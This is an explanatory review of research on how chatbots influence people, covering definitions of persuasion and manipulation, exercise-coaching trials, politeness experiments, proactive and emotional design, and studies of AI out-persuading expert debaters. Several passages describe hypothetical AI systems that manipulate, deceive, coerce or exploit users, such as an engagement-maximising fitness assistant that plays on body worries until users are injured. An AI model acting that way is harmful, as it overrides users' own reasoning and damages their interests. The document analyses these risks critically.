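# The Social Influence of Chatbots: Persuasion, Behaviour Change and the Evidence from Health, Education and Customer Service

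## What counts as social influence by a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in natural language, in writing or aloud. Companies use chatbots to deal with customers, universities use them as tutors, and health services offer them to people who want to exercise more or cope with low mood. Many of these organisations hope that chatbots will change people's behaviour as well as answer their questions, for example by getting students to keep practising or patients to move more. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have therefore asked whether conversations with chatbots change people, and they use an older term, social influence, for such changes.

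The sociologist Lisa Rashotte defined social influence in 2007 as a change in a person's thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour that results from interaction with another individual or a group. This covers both a friend's tip about a film and a therapist's work with a patient, and the change need not be intended. Other definitions rule out machines. The Behaviour Change Intervention Ontology, a standard vocabulary that *Linking behaviour change techniques to mechanisms of action* applies, classes social influence as an interpersonal process, which requires at least two human beings. By that definition, a chatbot could inform or remind a user but not influence one socially. Researchers who study chatbots drop this requirement and measure changes in the user, which can occur whether or not the other party is human.

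### Systems with an aim for the user

In *Social Influence Dialogue Systems*, Chawla, Shi and colleagues (2023) based a new category of software on Rashotte's definition. Developers had mostly sorted dialogue systems, which are programs that hold conversations, into two types. Task-oriented systems help users finish something they already want done, such as booking a flight, while open-domain systems chat about anything, for company. Programs that persuade, negotiate or counsel fit neither type well, so Chawla and colleagues proposed another, the social influence dialogue system, which acts on users' thoughts and emotions through conversation and so changes their opinions or behaviour.

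Their opening example is a chatbot that motivates people to exercise. A user has signed up for it but, for the time being, does not feel like exercising. The chatbot makes small talk and responds with sympathy, which helps to keep a relationship going over weeks, and it also uses persuasive strategies to get the user moving. It has a definite goal, so it is not there merely for company. Yet it does not resemble a booking service either. Somebody who asks for a flight to Lisbon wants to go to Lisbon, and the program has done its work once it supplies the ticket. The exercise chatbot's goal is that the user should walk tonight, and tonight the user would rather stay on the sofa. The program has to take an active part if anything is to change. (Strictly speaking the goal belongs to the people who designed the program and run it.)

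This user shares the goal in the long run, or would not have signed up. A shop's chatbot that bargains over a price may not share a goal with the customer, who loses every pound it gains. Chawla and colleagues put both cases in the same category, along with counselling by text message and appeals for charity. They allow this category to overlap with the older headings. Haggling over a second-hand bicycle, for example, is a task, but the buyer can complete it only by influencing the seller. Their test is whether the system has the goal of influencing its partner.

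They acknowledge that this leaves out unplanned influence, which Rashotte's definition includes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them. In an experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had most of their 616 participants talk aloud with a chatbot about whether feminism had gone too far. Opinions became more pro-feminist even when the researchers gave the chatbot no position to defend. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using a language model also had an unplanned effect, temporarily shifting people's value priorities towards personal concerns. A chatbot can therefore have social influence without belonging to Chawla's category.

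### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

Persuasion is an attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. The attempt may fail, so persuasion can occur without influence. Ethicists care a good deal about how the attempt works. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the usual division in medical ethics: rational persuasion uses reason and argument, coercion uses threats (on some accounts also offers) that a person cannot resist, and manipulation is everything in between. This division defines manipulation only by exclusion, and later writers have tried to say what its various forms have in common.

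The exercise chatbot persuades rationally if it explains what regular walking does for the heart and leaves the user to weigh the reasons. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, imagine a fitness assistant trained by its developers to maximise engagement. The assistant withholds information about the risks of excessive exercise, or plays on users' worries about their bodies with a message about getting "date ready", and users keep exercising until they injure themselves.

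Deception leads a person to believe something false. An exercise chatbot would deceive users if it told them that one missed week had undone a month of training and its designers knew this was false. Definitions of deception usually require an intention to mislead, which makes them hard to apply to language models, because these can produce plausible falsehoods that nobody intended but that still misinform users.

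A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. The chatbot might put a twenty-minute walk at the top of its list of suggestions for tomorrow. Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses a surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that this makes patients more willing to have the operation. Defenders reply that the surgeon must put the figure one way or the other, just as something must come first in any list. The entry counters that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door.

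Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. A workplace chatbot would coerce an employee if it threatened to report their missed exercise sessions to a manager who could fire them. Exploitation, a related form of influence, takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of an online casino whose software identifies likely addicts and offers them free bets when they are about to leave.

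These forms overlap. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and both as forms of persuasion. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session. Guilt trips and nagging are commonly counted as manipulation even though their targets notice them. This conflicts with an influential account that defines manipulation as influence whose workings the target does not notice.

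Bickmore, Gruber and Picard (2005), in *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, tested an animated exercise adviser named Laura. One participant felt bad about having to answer that exercise was impossible that day, and said that Laura's next question, whether the participant was sure, prompted some thought. The guilt and the reflection came within seconds of each other, so it would be hard to establish which of them had an effect, if either did.

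Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation is harmful even when it has no effect, because the attempt itself disregards the person's right to deliberate. Further harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the person's interests. Rational persuasion can also cause harm, for instance when sound reasons lead someone with an undiagnosed heart condition to take up running. The method of influence and its outcome therefore need to be assessed separately.

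### Why a user can like a chatbot and not change

Chawla and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate a social influence system on three axes. Linguistic performance is the quality of the language, such as its fluency and consistency. Influence outcome is the change itself, measured by something countable, such as the price agreed or the weight lost. Partner perception is the user's view of the system, including satisfaction, liking and willingness to talk again. They point out that a buyer who gets a bargain but leaves the seller furious has arguably failed as a negotiator. In health and education, the opposite failure, a pleasant conversation that changes nothing, matters at least as much.

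*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial with students in Lausanne. Some students exercised alone, some had a human partner, and some had Alex, a chatbot in the role of a fellow exerciser. The researchers measured the bond between partners with part of a questionnaire on the working alliance, which covers the bond between a client and a helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. On a seven-point scale, students rated their bond with Alex at about 4.0 to 4.5, while students with human partners rated theirs at about 2.5 to 2.7. Students with Alex showed no corresponding gain in the steps recorded by their phones. Relative to each group's starting point, they fell slightly behind students who had no partner. More than half of the participants dropped out of the step record before the end, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain,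 but there is no sign of the benefit that the stronger bond might suggest.

The interviews make this less surprising. One student received kind words from Alex but felt no more motivated than before. Another already spent one and a half to two hours commuting and had trouble fitting in 10,000 steps. Students can like a chatbot just because the conversation is agreeable, but walking takes time that a chatbot cannot free up.

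Frantzi and colleagues similarly found that their chatbot's flattery shaped how participants experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed. The finding is weaker than it sounds because nearly every conversation contained flattery, leaving few without it for comparison. It is still some evidence against assuming that a satisfied user has been persuaded.

### From belief to benefit

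Some outcomes of a chatbot's influence follow more directly from the conversation than others. After a chat, the reluctant exerciser may agree more firmly that walking is healthy, which is a change of belief. They may also form an intention to walk tomorrow, take that walk, and eventually develop a habit that lasts for months. The most distant outcome is the benefit the habit was meant to bring, such as lower blood pressure. Attitude outcomes measure what people say they think, for example their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, while behavioural outcomes measure what people do.

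Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and commitments to act in experiments with 10,101 people. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for at least five exchanges, and rated it again. They could then commit to an action in principle and, in a further task, commit money. A commitment of money is better evidence than a rating because it costs the participant something, but it is still little evidence of what that person will do in three months.

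People drop away at every stage. They intend to walk and forget, or walk for a fortnight and stop, or keep up a habit too slight to affect their health. A result at one stage is therefore weak evidence for the next. People can also skip the early stages and act without having changed their minds. TheoryHub's *Social Influence Theory* summarises three responses to influence distinguished by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. In compliance, people act to win approval or avoid trouble; in identification, they act because they value their relationship with the influencer; and in internalisation, they act because the behaviour agrees with their own values. Only internalised behaviour should reliably continue once the influencer is gone. One of Laura's users was slightly motivated by knowing that the question about exercise would come, and found it harder to get going once nobody was checking. Step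 counts from during the programme do not distinguish such a user from one who has come to enjoy walking.

### Scripted chatbots and language models

Laura was a scripted chatbot. Bickmore and colleagues wrote the dialogue for all thirty days in advance, as a network of more than 1,000 possible moves, and users mostly replied by choosing from a menu. Alex ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and that composes each reply afresh. When Alex messaged a student unprompted, the researchers' software gave the model the student's username, the day and the steps so far.

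Researchers who script a chatbot know every sentence it can say, and they can remove the sympathetic ones to measure their effect. But despite the thousand moves, most of Laura's users found the conversations very repetitive at some point. A language model can discuss almost any subject a user raises. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that it can also adapt a manipulative strategy to the user's replies as they arrive, in conversations that humans mostly don't review. Because every conversation in a trial of a language-model chatbot is different, it is harder to say what produced the result.

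### How a trial measures influence

To credit a change to a chatbot, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it, and comparing users before and after does not tell them this. In the trial by Silacci and colleagues, students without any partner walked less in the three months from the end of October 2024 and more in the three months after, probably because of winter and the exam period. Students with the chatbot, Alex, had a similar dip and recovery, so researchers who studied only them might have attributed the dip to the chatbot.

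A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison group. This tends to spread motivated and unmotivated people evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the chatbot if it is too large to be explained by chance. That conclusion is weaker when many people drop out, because those who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other.

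The effect a trial measures depends on what the comparison group gets. People on a waiting list receive nothing during the trial and the chatbot afterwards. Comparing them with chatbot users shows whether the chatbot beats nothing, but the difference also includes the effects of taking part, such as attention and the hope of improvement. An active control group gets another activity instead, such as reading a leaflet or having a neutral chat. Frantzi and colleagues had their control group record their own views on feminism, to separate the chatbot's effect from that of thinking the matter over. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read information cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did. Bickmore and colleagues used three groups, all of which got a pedometer, exercise goals and web pages for recording progress. One group had nothing else, another also talked with a businesslike version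 of the chatbot, Laura, and the third talked with a version that added small talk, humour and sympathy. Comparing the two Laura groups isolates the effect of her warmth.

Suppose people with an exercise chatbot walk an average of 10 minutes a week more than a control group. A different sample of people would have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, which researchers calculate by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated trials. If the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from their group's average, is 50 minutes, then with 100 people in each group the interval runs from about −4 to 24 minutes, so the result is compatible with no effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 minutes.

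Trials use different scales, and to compare them researchers calculate the standardised mean difference (SMD), the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

SMD = 10 minutes ÷ 50 minutes = 0.2

Researchers can use the standardised mean difference (SMD) to compare a trial that counted minutes with one that used a questionnaire. By a common convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. However, the SMD depends on how much participants vary. If a chatbot increases walking by ten minutes a week, the SMD is 0.2 in a group with a standard deviation of 50 minutes, but 0.4 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 25. Readers cannot judge from either figure whether the extra ten minutes are worth having.

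The averages that Bickmore and colleagues published allow the same calculation for Laura's warmth. Users rated their liking for the warm version at 5.21 out of 7 and for the businesslike version at 4.61, an SMD of about 0.45. Near the end of the programme, users of the warm version were active for more than 30 minutes on an average of 6.22 days and users of the businesslike version on 6.25, an SMD of almost zero. For days with more than 10,000 steps, the SMD was about −0.15, slightly in favour of the businesslike version. With around 30 people in each group, each SMD has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 in either direction. Warmth may therefore have helped or hindered exercise by a moderate amount that the trial was too small to detect. Bickmore and colleagues cited the small number of participants and the short programme as reasons for finding no difference in exercise.

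## How can taking the initiative or showing emotion influence a user?

Laura's small talk and sympathy could affect exercise only if people react to a friendly program somewhat as they would to a friendly person. Designers make the same assumption when they build a proactive chatbot, meaning one that starts conversations, raises topics or offers help unasked. They also make it when they give a chatbot emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise a user's emotional state and respond appropriately. Having this ability does not imply that the chatbot feels anything. The assumption comes largely from experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s.

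### Social rules applied to computers

*Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described early results in which even experienced computer users judged computers by social rules. For example, they treated a computer's praise of another computer as more valid than its praise of itself.

The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. A desktop computer presented each student with twenty facts about American culture, set a quiz and then praised its own teaching. The student then rated the session either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 on the other. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that participants afterwards denied having been polite.

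*Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* describes other experiments in which people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own team, even when the team shared only a colour. People also did more work for a computer that had helped them with a web search than for a different one. This last result is a behavioural outcome, so it is closer to what a health or teaching chatbot is meant to achieve.

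Reeves and Nass concluded in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond to computers and television just as they respond to other people. They argued that humans evolved when only living creatures, chiefly other humans, behaved socially, so a social cue such as praise triggers an automatic response whatever the person believes about its source. If so, everyone should respond socially to computers, however much experience they have with them.

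Heyselaar tested this in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 participants (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The original experiment had about ten people in each group and found a difference equivalent to an SMD of roughly 1.5, which is unusually large. The repeat found an SMD of −0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.34 either way. This rules out an effect close to the original size, but a small effect is still possible.

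Heyselaar suggests people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But the experiment did not vary novelty, and Heyselaar concedes that today's participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The desktop computer was also unlike most chatbots, since it had no face and never called itself "I".

Experiments with chatbots have produced mixed results. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a close replication of a 2019 experiment on companies' chatbots. A human-like writing style still increased social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody, which in turn made users like the brand more, though the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner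 was, not on which of the two they thought it was.

People do not apply every social rule to chatbots, though. Among 2,658 participants in the experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), rejecting a generous offer seemed more acceptable when it came from a language model than when it came from a person. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness towards AI declines during a conversation, faster than it does between humans. The classic experiments also mostly used single sessions with computers that remembered nothing, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide to months with a chatbot that remembers its user. Designers can therefore expect some social response but cannot assume a particular favour or kind word will work as it does between people.

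### Eleven social characteristics

Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, wanted to find out which social behaviours are worth building into a chatbot. They searched 56 papers on text chatbots for anything that changed how users saw or treated a chatbot, and sorted the results into eleven characteristics in three groups.

| Group | Characteristic | What the chatbot does |
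|---|---|---|
| Conversational intelligence | Proactivity | Starts exchanges, suggests topics, adds information, asks follow-up questions |
| | Conscientiousness | Follows the conversation and shows that it does |
| | Communicability | Makes clear what it can do |
| Social intelligence | Damage control | Copes with abuse, testing and its own failures |
| | Thoroughness | Uses language precisely and consistently |
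| | Manners | Greets, apologises, takes turns, ends conversations |
| | Moral agency | Behaves in ways that users can read as a sense of right and wrong |
| | Emotional intelligence | Recognises feelings and responds with understanding |
| | Personalisation | Adapts to the individual user |
| Personification | Identity | Presents a persona, for example with a name or gender |
| | Personality | Shows consistent traits, such as a sense of humour |

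A chatbot's characteristics depend on one another. One chatbot in the survey took the initiative by picking a new topic at random whenever it was stuck, but the topics had nothing to do with the conversation. A chatbot that is proactive without being conscientious (attentive to the conversation) is likely to interrupt the user.

Most of the benefits that Chaves and Gerosa list concern how users see the chatbot, such as whether it seems engaging or believable. Chawla and colleagues would class these as partner perception. Chaves and Gerosa's model lists features to build and test, so it does not explain the steps by which those features would change behaviour. Other researchers have worked out such steps in more detail for proactivity and emotional intelligence.

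### Taking the initiative

A chatbot that only answers cannot reach a person who has forgotten to open it. A proactive one can remind somebody of a walk they meant to take, suggest one they had not thought of, or ask in the evening whether it happened. (It can also volunteer information, which may persuade by its content whoever starts the exchange.)

Health researchers have developed the idea as the just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), a programme that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing state. The framework that Nahum-Shani and colleagues set out in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* gives such a programme a long-term goal, such as better health, and a short-term one, such as a walk today. At set decision points, the software applies a decision rule to its data about the user to select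 one of several kinds of support, or none.

Brill, Vinay and colleagues (2025) built a simple version and tested it for two weeks with 15 older adults in the early stages of cognitive decline. Users chose between two scripted chatbots, Elsa and Erik, which behaved the same way.

Elsa first checked whether there was an occasion to intervene. At an hour in the early afternoon that the user had picked, it asked whether they had already done that day's activity, such as a half-hour walk or a call to a friend. Other systems can infer a need from sensors, for example low mood from changes in the voice. Asking is simpler and hides nothing from the user, but every question interrupts them. The questions may also produce some of the effect credited to the advice, as Laura's did for one user.

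The chatbot then has to judge whether the user is receptive, meaning willing and able to engage with a message at that moment. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) distinguishes receptivity from availability. Somebody on the sofa with a phone in hand is available, but after a bad day they may not want a message about walking. *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* lists influences on receptivity such as who the user is with, what they are doing, their later appointments, their mood, and how frequent and complex the messages are.

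Elsa asked whether the user could do the activity later. According to *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App*, the designers of Ally, a chatbot that promotes physical activity, chose to measure receptivity by whether and how fast people reply to notifications, and to look for phone-sensor data that predict this. A reply is an imperfect sign, since a user can answer at once without doing any exercise. Designers have also paid less attention to receptivity than to need. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* reports that most of the apps' measurements could have shown when a user needed support but not when the user would accept it.

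Elsa had a fixed activity for each day, so choosing the message was easy. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a system that learns which type of message to send. Its bandit algorithm tries the options, records how people respond in which circumstances, and gradually favours the types that work best while still trying the others occasionally. A language model then words the message for the individual. Researchers can still inspect why the system chose a given type. Participants rated personalised messages as much more acceptable than standard ones, but acceptability is only an attitude outcome.

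Elsa also had rules that limited its prompting. It made no suggestion if the user had done the activity or had no time for it, and after a suggestion it asked only once, in the evening, whether the user had followed it. Participants each reported an undone activity only about four times in two weeks, so on most days Elsa had no reason to make a suggestion. Chaves and Gerosa describe a tourism chatbot without such rules, which kept giving information to users who had already stated a decision and left them confused and undecided.

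### When is a message worth sending?

A small invented example shows how sure of a user's receptivity a chatbot needs to be. Suppose a reminder to walk does an amount of good b if the user is receptive and an amount of harm c, through annoyance, if the user is not. If p is the probability that the user is receptive, the chatbot should send the reminder when the expected good exceeds the expected harm:

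p·b > (1 − p)·c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.17. At p = 0.3, the expected good is 0.3 and the expected harm is 0.14, so the reminder is worth sending. At p = 0.1, the expected good is 0.1 and the expected harm is 0.18, so the chatbot should not send it.

The answer depends heavily on c, which is hard to measure. If annoyance does as much harm as a well-timed reminder does good (c = 1), the threshold for p rises to 0.5. If designers ignore annoyance, c is zero and a chatbot following the rule writes at every opportunity. Annoyance probably also grows with repetition. If three ignored reminders raised c to 0.6, p would have to exceed 0.375. A chatbot limited to one message a day must also consider whether a later message would be more useful. If p is 0.3 at noon and the chatbot expects it to be 0.6 at six o'clock, it should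 wait.

Chaves and Gerosa's survey describes several reasons users may dislike a chatbot that takes the initiative. One is bad timing. Office workers disliked unsolicited messages whether they came from a chatbot or a colleague. Another is loss of privacy. Employees who saw a mock-up of a chatbot that would read their group chat to make suggestions felt that it represented their supervisors. Users can also feel controlled. In a study that used a chatbot to collect reports of people's experiences, seven of 13 participants were irritated, often because it directed them to specific places. Another chatbot annoyed users by checking on office tasks twice a day, and its designers changed it to ask at times agreed with the user.

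Better predictions of when users are receptive should improve the timing of messages, but they usually require more data about users' movements and habits. Letting users choose the hour, as Elsa did, avoids the need for this data, but it cannot allow for an unexpectedly bad afternoon. *It felt more real* (2025) reports on a pilot of MiWaves, a health app whose algorithm learned how likely it should be to send a message. In the pilot, 73% of participants said that no message had come at an inconvenient time, but this does not establish that the algorithm did better than a sensible fixed schedule would have.

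Language models have so far changed the wording of proactive messages more than their timing. Alex could write a new message about a student's step count, but ordinary software prompted it to do so. *Graphing the Everyday* describes a trial in which language models sent just-in-time messages in cardiac rehabilitation, and calls the results promising but brittle. It proposes having users describe their routines, which gives the system a structured account of when they expect to be reachable.

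If a chatbot's initiative works because of good timing, the same messages should be less effective when sent at random moments. Researchers can test this with a micro-randomised trial, the design planned for Ally, which repeatedly randomises what each person receives. If messages work purely as reminders, their effect should end soon after they stop.

### Recognising and expressing emotion

In *Affective Conversational Agents* (2023), Hernandez, Suh and colleagues divide emotional skill into perceiving, responding to and simulating emotion. If a user writes that a project has gone badly, a chatbot can perceive emotion by identifying disappointment from the words, tone and context. It can respond by acknowledging that the disappointment is understandable and asking how it can help. It can simulate emotion by adding that the news makes it sad.

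Hernandez and colleagues asked 745 employees of a large American technology company which emotional abilities they wanted in 32 applications. On average, 66% wanted the application to perceive emotion, 62% wanted it to respond to emotion and 35% wanted it to simulate feeling. Most were engineers or other technical staff, but their answers suggest that many users would welcome sympathy from a chatbot that did not claim to have feelings.

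A chatbot can misjudge a user's situation, choose the wrong response or show too much emotion. Chaves and Gerosa cite a proposal that when a user asks the time, a chatbot should ask whether they cannot sleep. At three in the morning, this would be considerate if the guess were right, but odd if the user were about to catch a train. Even after guessing correctly, the chatbot has to choose whether to comfort the user, give advice or continue with the task. It also needs to show emotion with restraint. Users called one chatbot "overly caring", and people who needed to block a stolen credit card objected to emojis.

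A language model can respond with sympathy to a disappointment that no scriptwriter foresaw, and it can adopt the user's way of writing. *Talking Past the Machine* summarises a 2026 theory that such mirroring creates closeness and trust by giving users an impression of mutual responsiveness. However, this flexibility leaves designers with less control over how much the chatbot claims to feel.

Language models also let researchers test machine-written emotion directly. In several earlier studies, a hidden person wrote the supposed chatbot's replies, so the results showed the effect of human writing presented as a machine's. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports two experiments that used replies written by either people or an AI. In the first, participants believed that every partner was human. After emotional questions,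 such as one about the most treasured memory of their lives, they felt closer to the partners whose replies came from the AI (SMD about 0.36). The AI's replies contained more about the self, feelings and relationships, although the memories in them belonged to fictional characters.

The second experiment varied whether the conversation partner was labelled as an AI or a human. Participants who correctly believed that they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner than those who believed it was human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they wrote shorter answers. They still felt closer to their partner as the conversation went on.

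### How emotion could lead to action

Feeling close to a chatbot does not change a user's behaviour by itself. Researchers have proposed that closeness leads to action through disclosure, reciprocity, trust or the working alliance, and these explanations make different predictions.

A user who feels understood may disclose more. For example, someone might admit that they avoid the gym because of embarrassment, not lack of time. Participants in one study that Chaves and Gerosa cite said that embarrassing questions would be easier to ask a chatbot because it would not judge them. Disclosure could help because it lets the chatbot give more fitting advice, or because putting a problem into words makes it clearer. Under both explanations, sympathetic replies should lead to more disclosure and then to a change in behaviour. They differ when the chatbot cannot use what it has learned. The benefit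 should then disappear if it comes from better advice, but remain if it comes from putting the problem into words.

Reciprocity means returning what one receives. In the closeness experiments, participants revealed somewhat more to partners who revealed more, though the correlation was weak (0.18). A user might likewise return a chatbot's kindness by agreeing to its request. If so, people should comply more with a chatbot that was kind to them than with a different one that makes the same request. Nass's group made this comparison after the web search. Agreeing in order to reciprocate would be compliance in Kelman's sense, so it should fade once the chatbot is gone. Heyselaar's result gives some reason for doubt, since people who feel no need to be polite to a computer may also feel no obligation to take a walk when it asks.

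Users who trust a chatbot may check its advice less. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) tested whether a chatbot can build such trust by professing feelings. They gave 193 students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that disclosed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions of its own. When the counsellor looked like a machine, intimacy was highest after slight disclosure and lower after deep disclosure, and trust tended to follow the same pattern. When it looked human, ratings generally rose with the depth of disclosure.

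If trust is what leads users to act on advice, they would probably follow a trusted chatbot's bad advice about as readily as its good advice. Trust would probably have the greatest effect when users cannot check the advice, and little effect on a student who already agrees with the advice but has no time to follow it.

*Digital encounters* suggests that tailored content may strengthen the working alliance. Brill and colleagues measured the alliance with a six-item questionnaire and got favourable ratings on some items, but they had no comparison group. If the alliance affects behaviour, a version of a chatbot that strengthens it should also produce more of the desired behaviour, and the alliance should improve before the behaviour does. The order matters because users who are already doing well may rate their chatbot more favourably.

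In the trial of Alex, a stronger bond brought no extra steps, which is evidence against the idea that a bond is enough to make people walk more. Agreement on tasks, another part of the alliance, may matter more. A commuting student might like a chatbot less than Alex but still walk more if they had agreed with it to get off the bus one stop early.

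## How persuasive are chatbots, and does it hold in everyday use?

Laura and Alex tried to influence people through a relationship that lasted weeks. A chatbot can also just argue for a position, and a text conversation of about 15 minutes can shift people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from experiments with the same design.

### The standard experiment

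A participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposal for government policy, from 0 to 100. They then discuss it in writing with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rate it again. An active control group chats about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. If average agreement rises from 40 to 54 after the persuasive conversation and from 40 to 41 after the neutral one, the chatbot's effect is 13 points. Subtracting the control group's change corrects for, among other things, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a milder one the next time. The outcome measured is attitude, usually within minutes of the conversation.

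In early comparisons, language models were about as persuasive as people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference. But the results varied widely. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, most of the variation came from the model used, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a newer model can be in live conversation.

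In a much larger study by the UK's AI Security Institute (a government research body) and others, more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the average shift at around 10 points and says conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single messages. Tailoring the arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

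### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with people who had increasing claims to expertise. Their first three studies covered 16,088 conversations, most about ten UK policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows each group's persuasive effect compared with a neutral chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

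| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
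| Professional canvassers | 19 employees of a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The best persuaders in each of the last three groups could win up to £1,000, which gave the experts good reason to try hard. The debaters also chose the policy questions by vote and averaged eight hours of paid research. Group averages might have hidden a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies. The highest of these estimates was 4 points below the AI's average.

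In the second study, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. To improve the humans, they gave 43 returning debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coached debaters wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same study.

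The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and message length. In the first study, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write messages of about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI averaged 55 words per message and waited 92 seconds before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction changed speed and length together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The result suggests that the AI's advantage depends on the medium. Nobody can speak 294 words in a second, so a chatbot that talks aloud may have a smaller lead or none. The chat software may also have slowed the humans more than ordinary messaging would, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. They were also arguing with strangers, whereas a doctor or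 a friend already has the person's trust.

### Why quantity matters

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes per conversation. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

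Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to slow down, its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while its ratings for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by six or seven. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

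More claims might persuade people because each adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or because people take the list's length as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

The number of claims is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims apparently had more effect. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?*, a 2025 interview published by the University of British Columbia, describes an earlier experiment in which the AI likewise wrote much more than its human rivals. It also credits the AI's success to practical help,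 such as naming particular vegan brands.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories by removing possible causes one at a time. The 2,193 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. In most versions of the experiment, a chatbot then argued against the theory. The chatbot reduced belief even when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, or instructed it to inform instead of persuade. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

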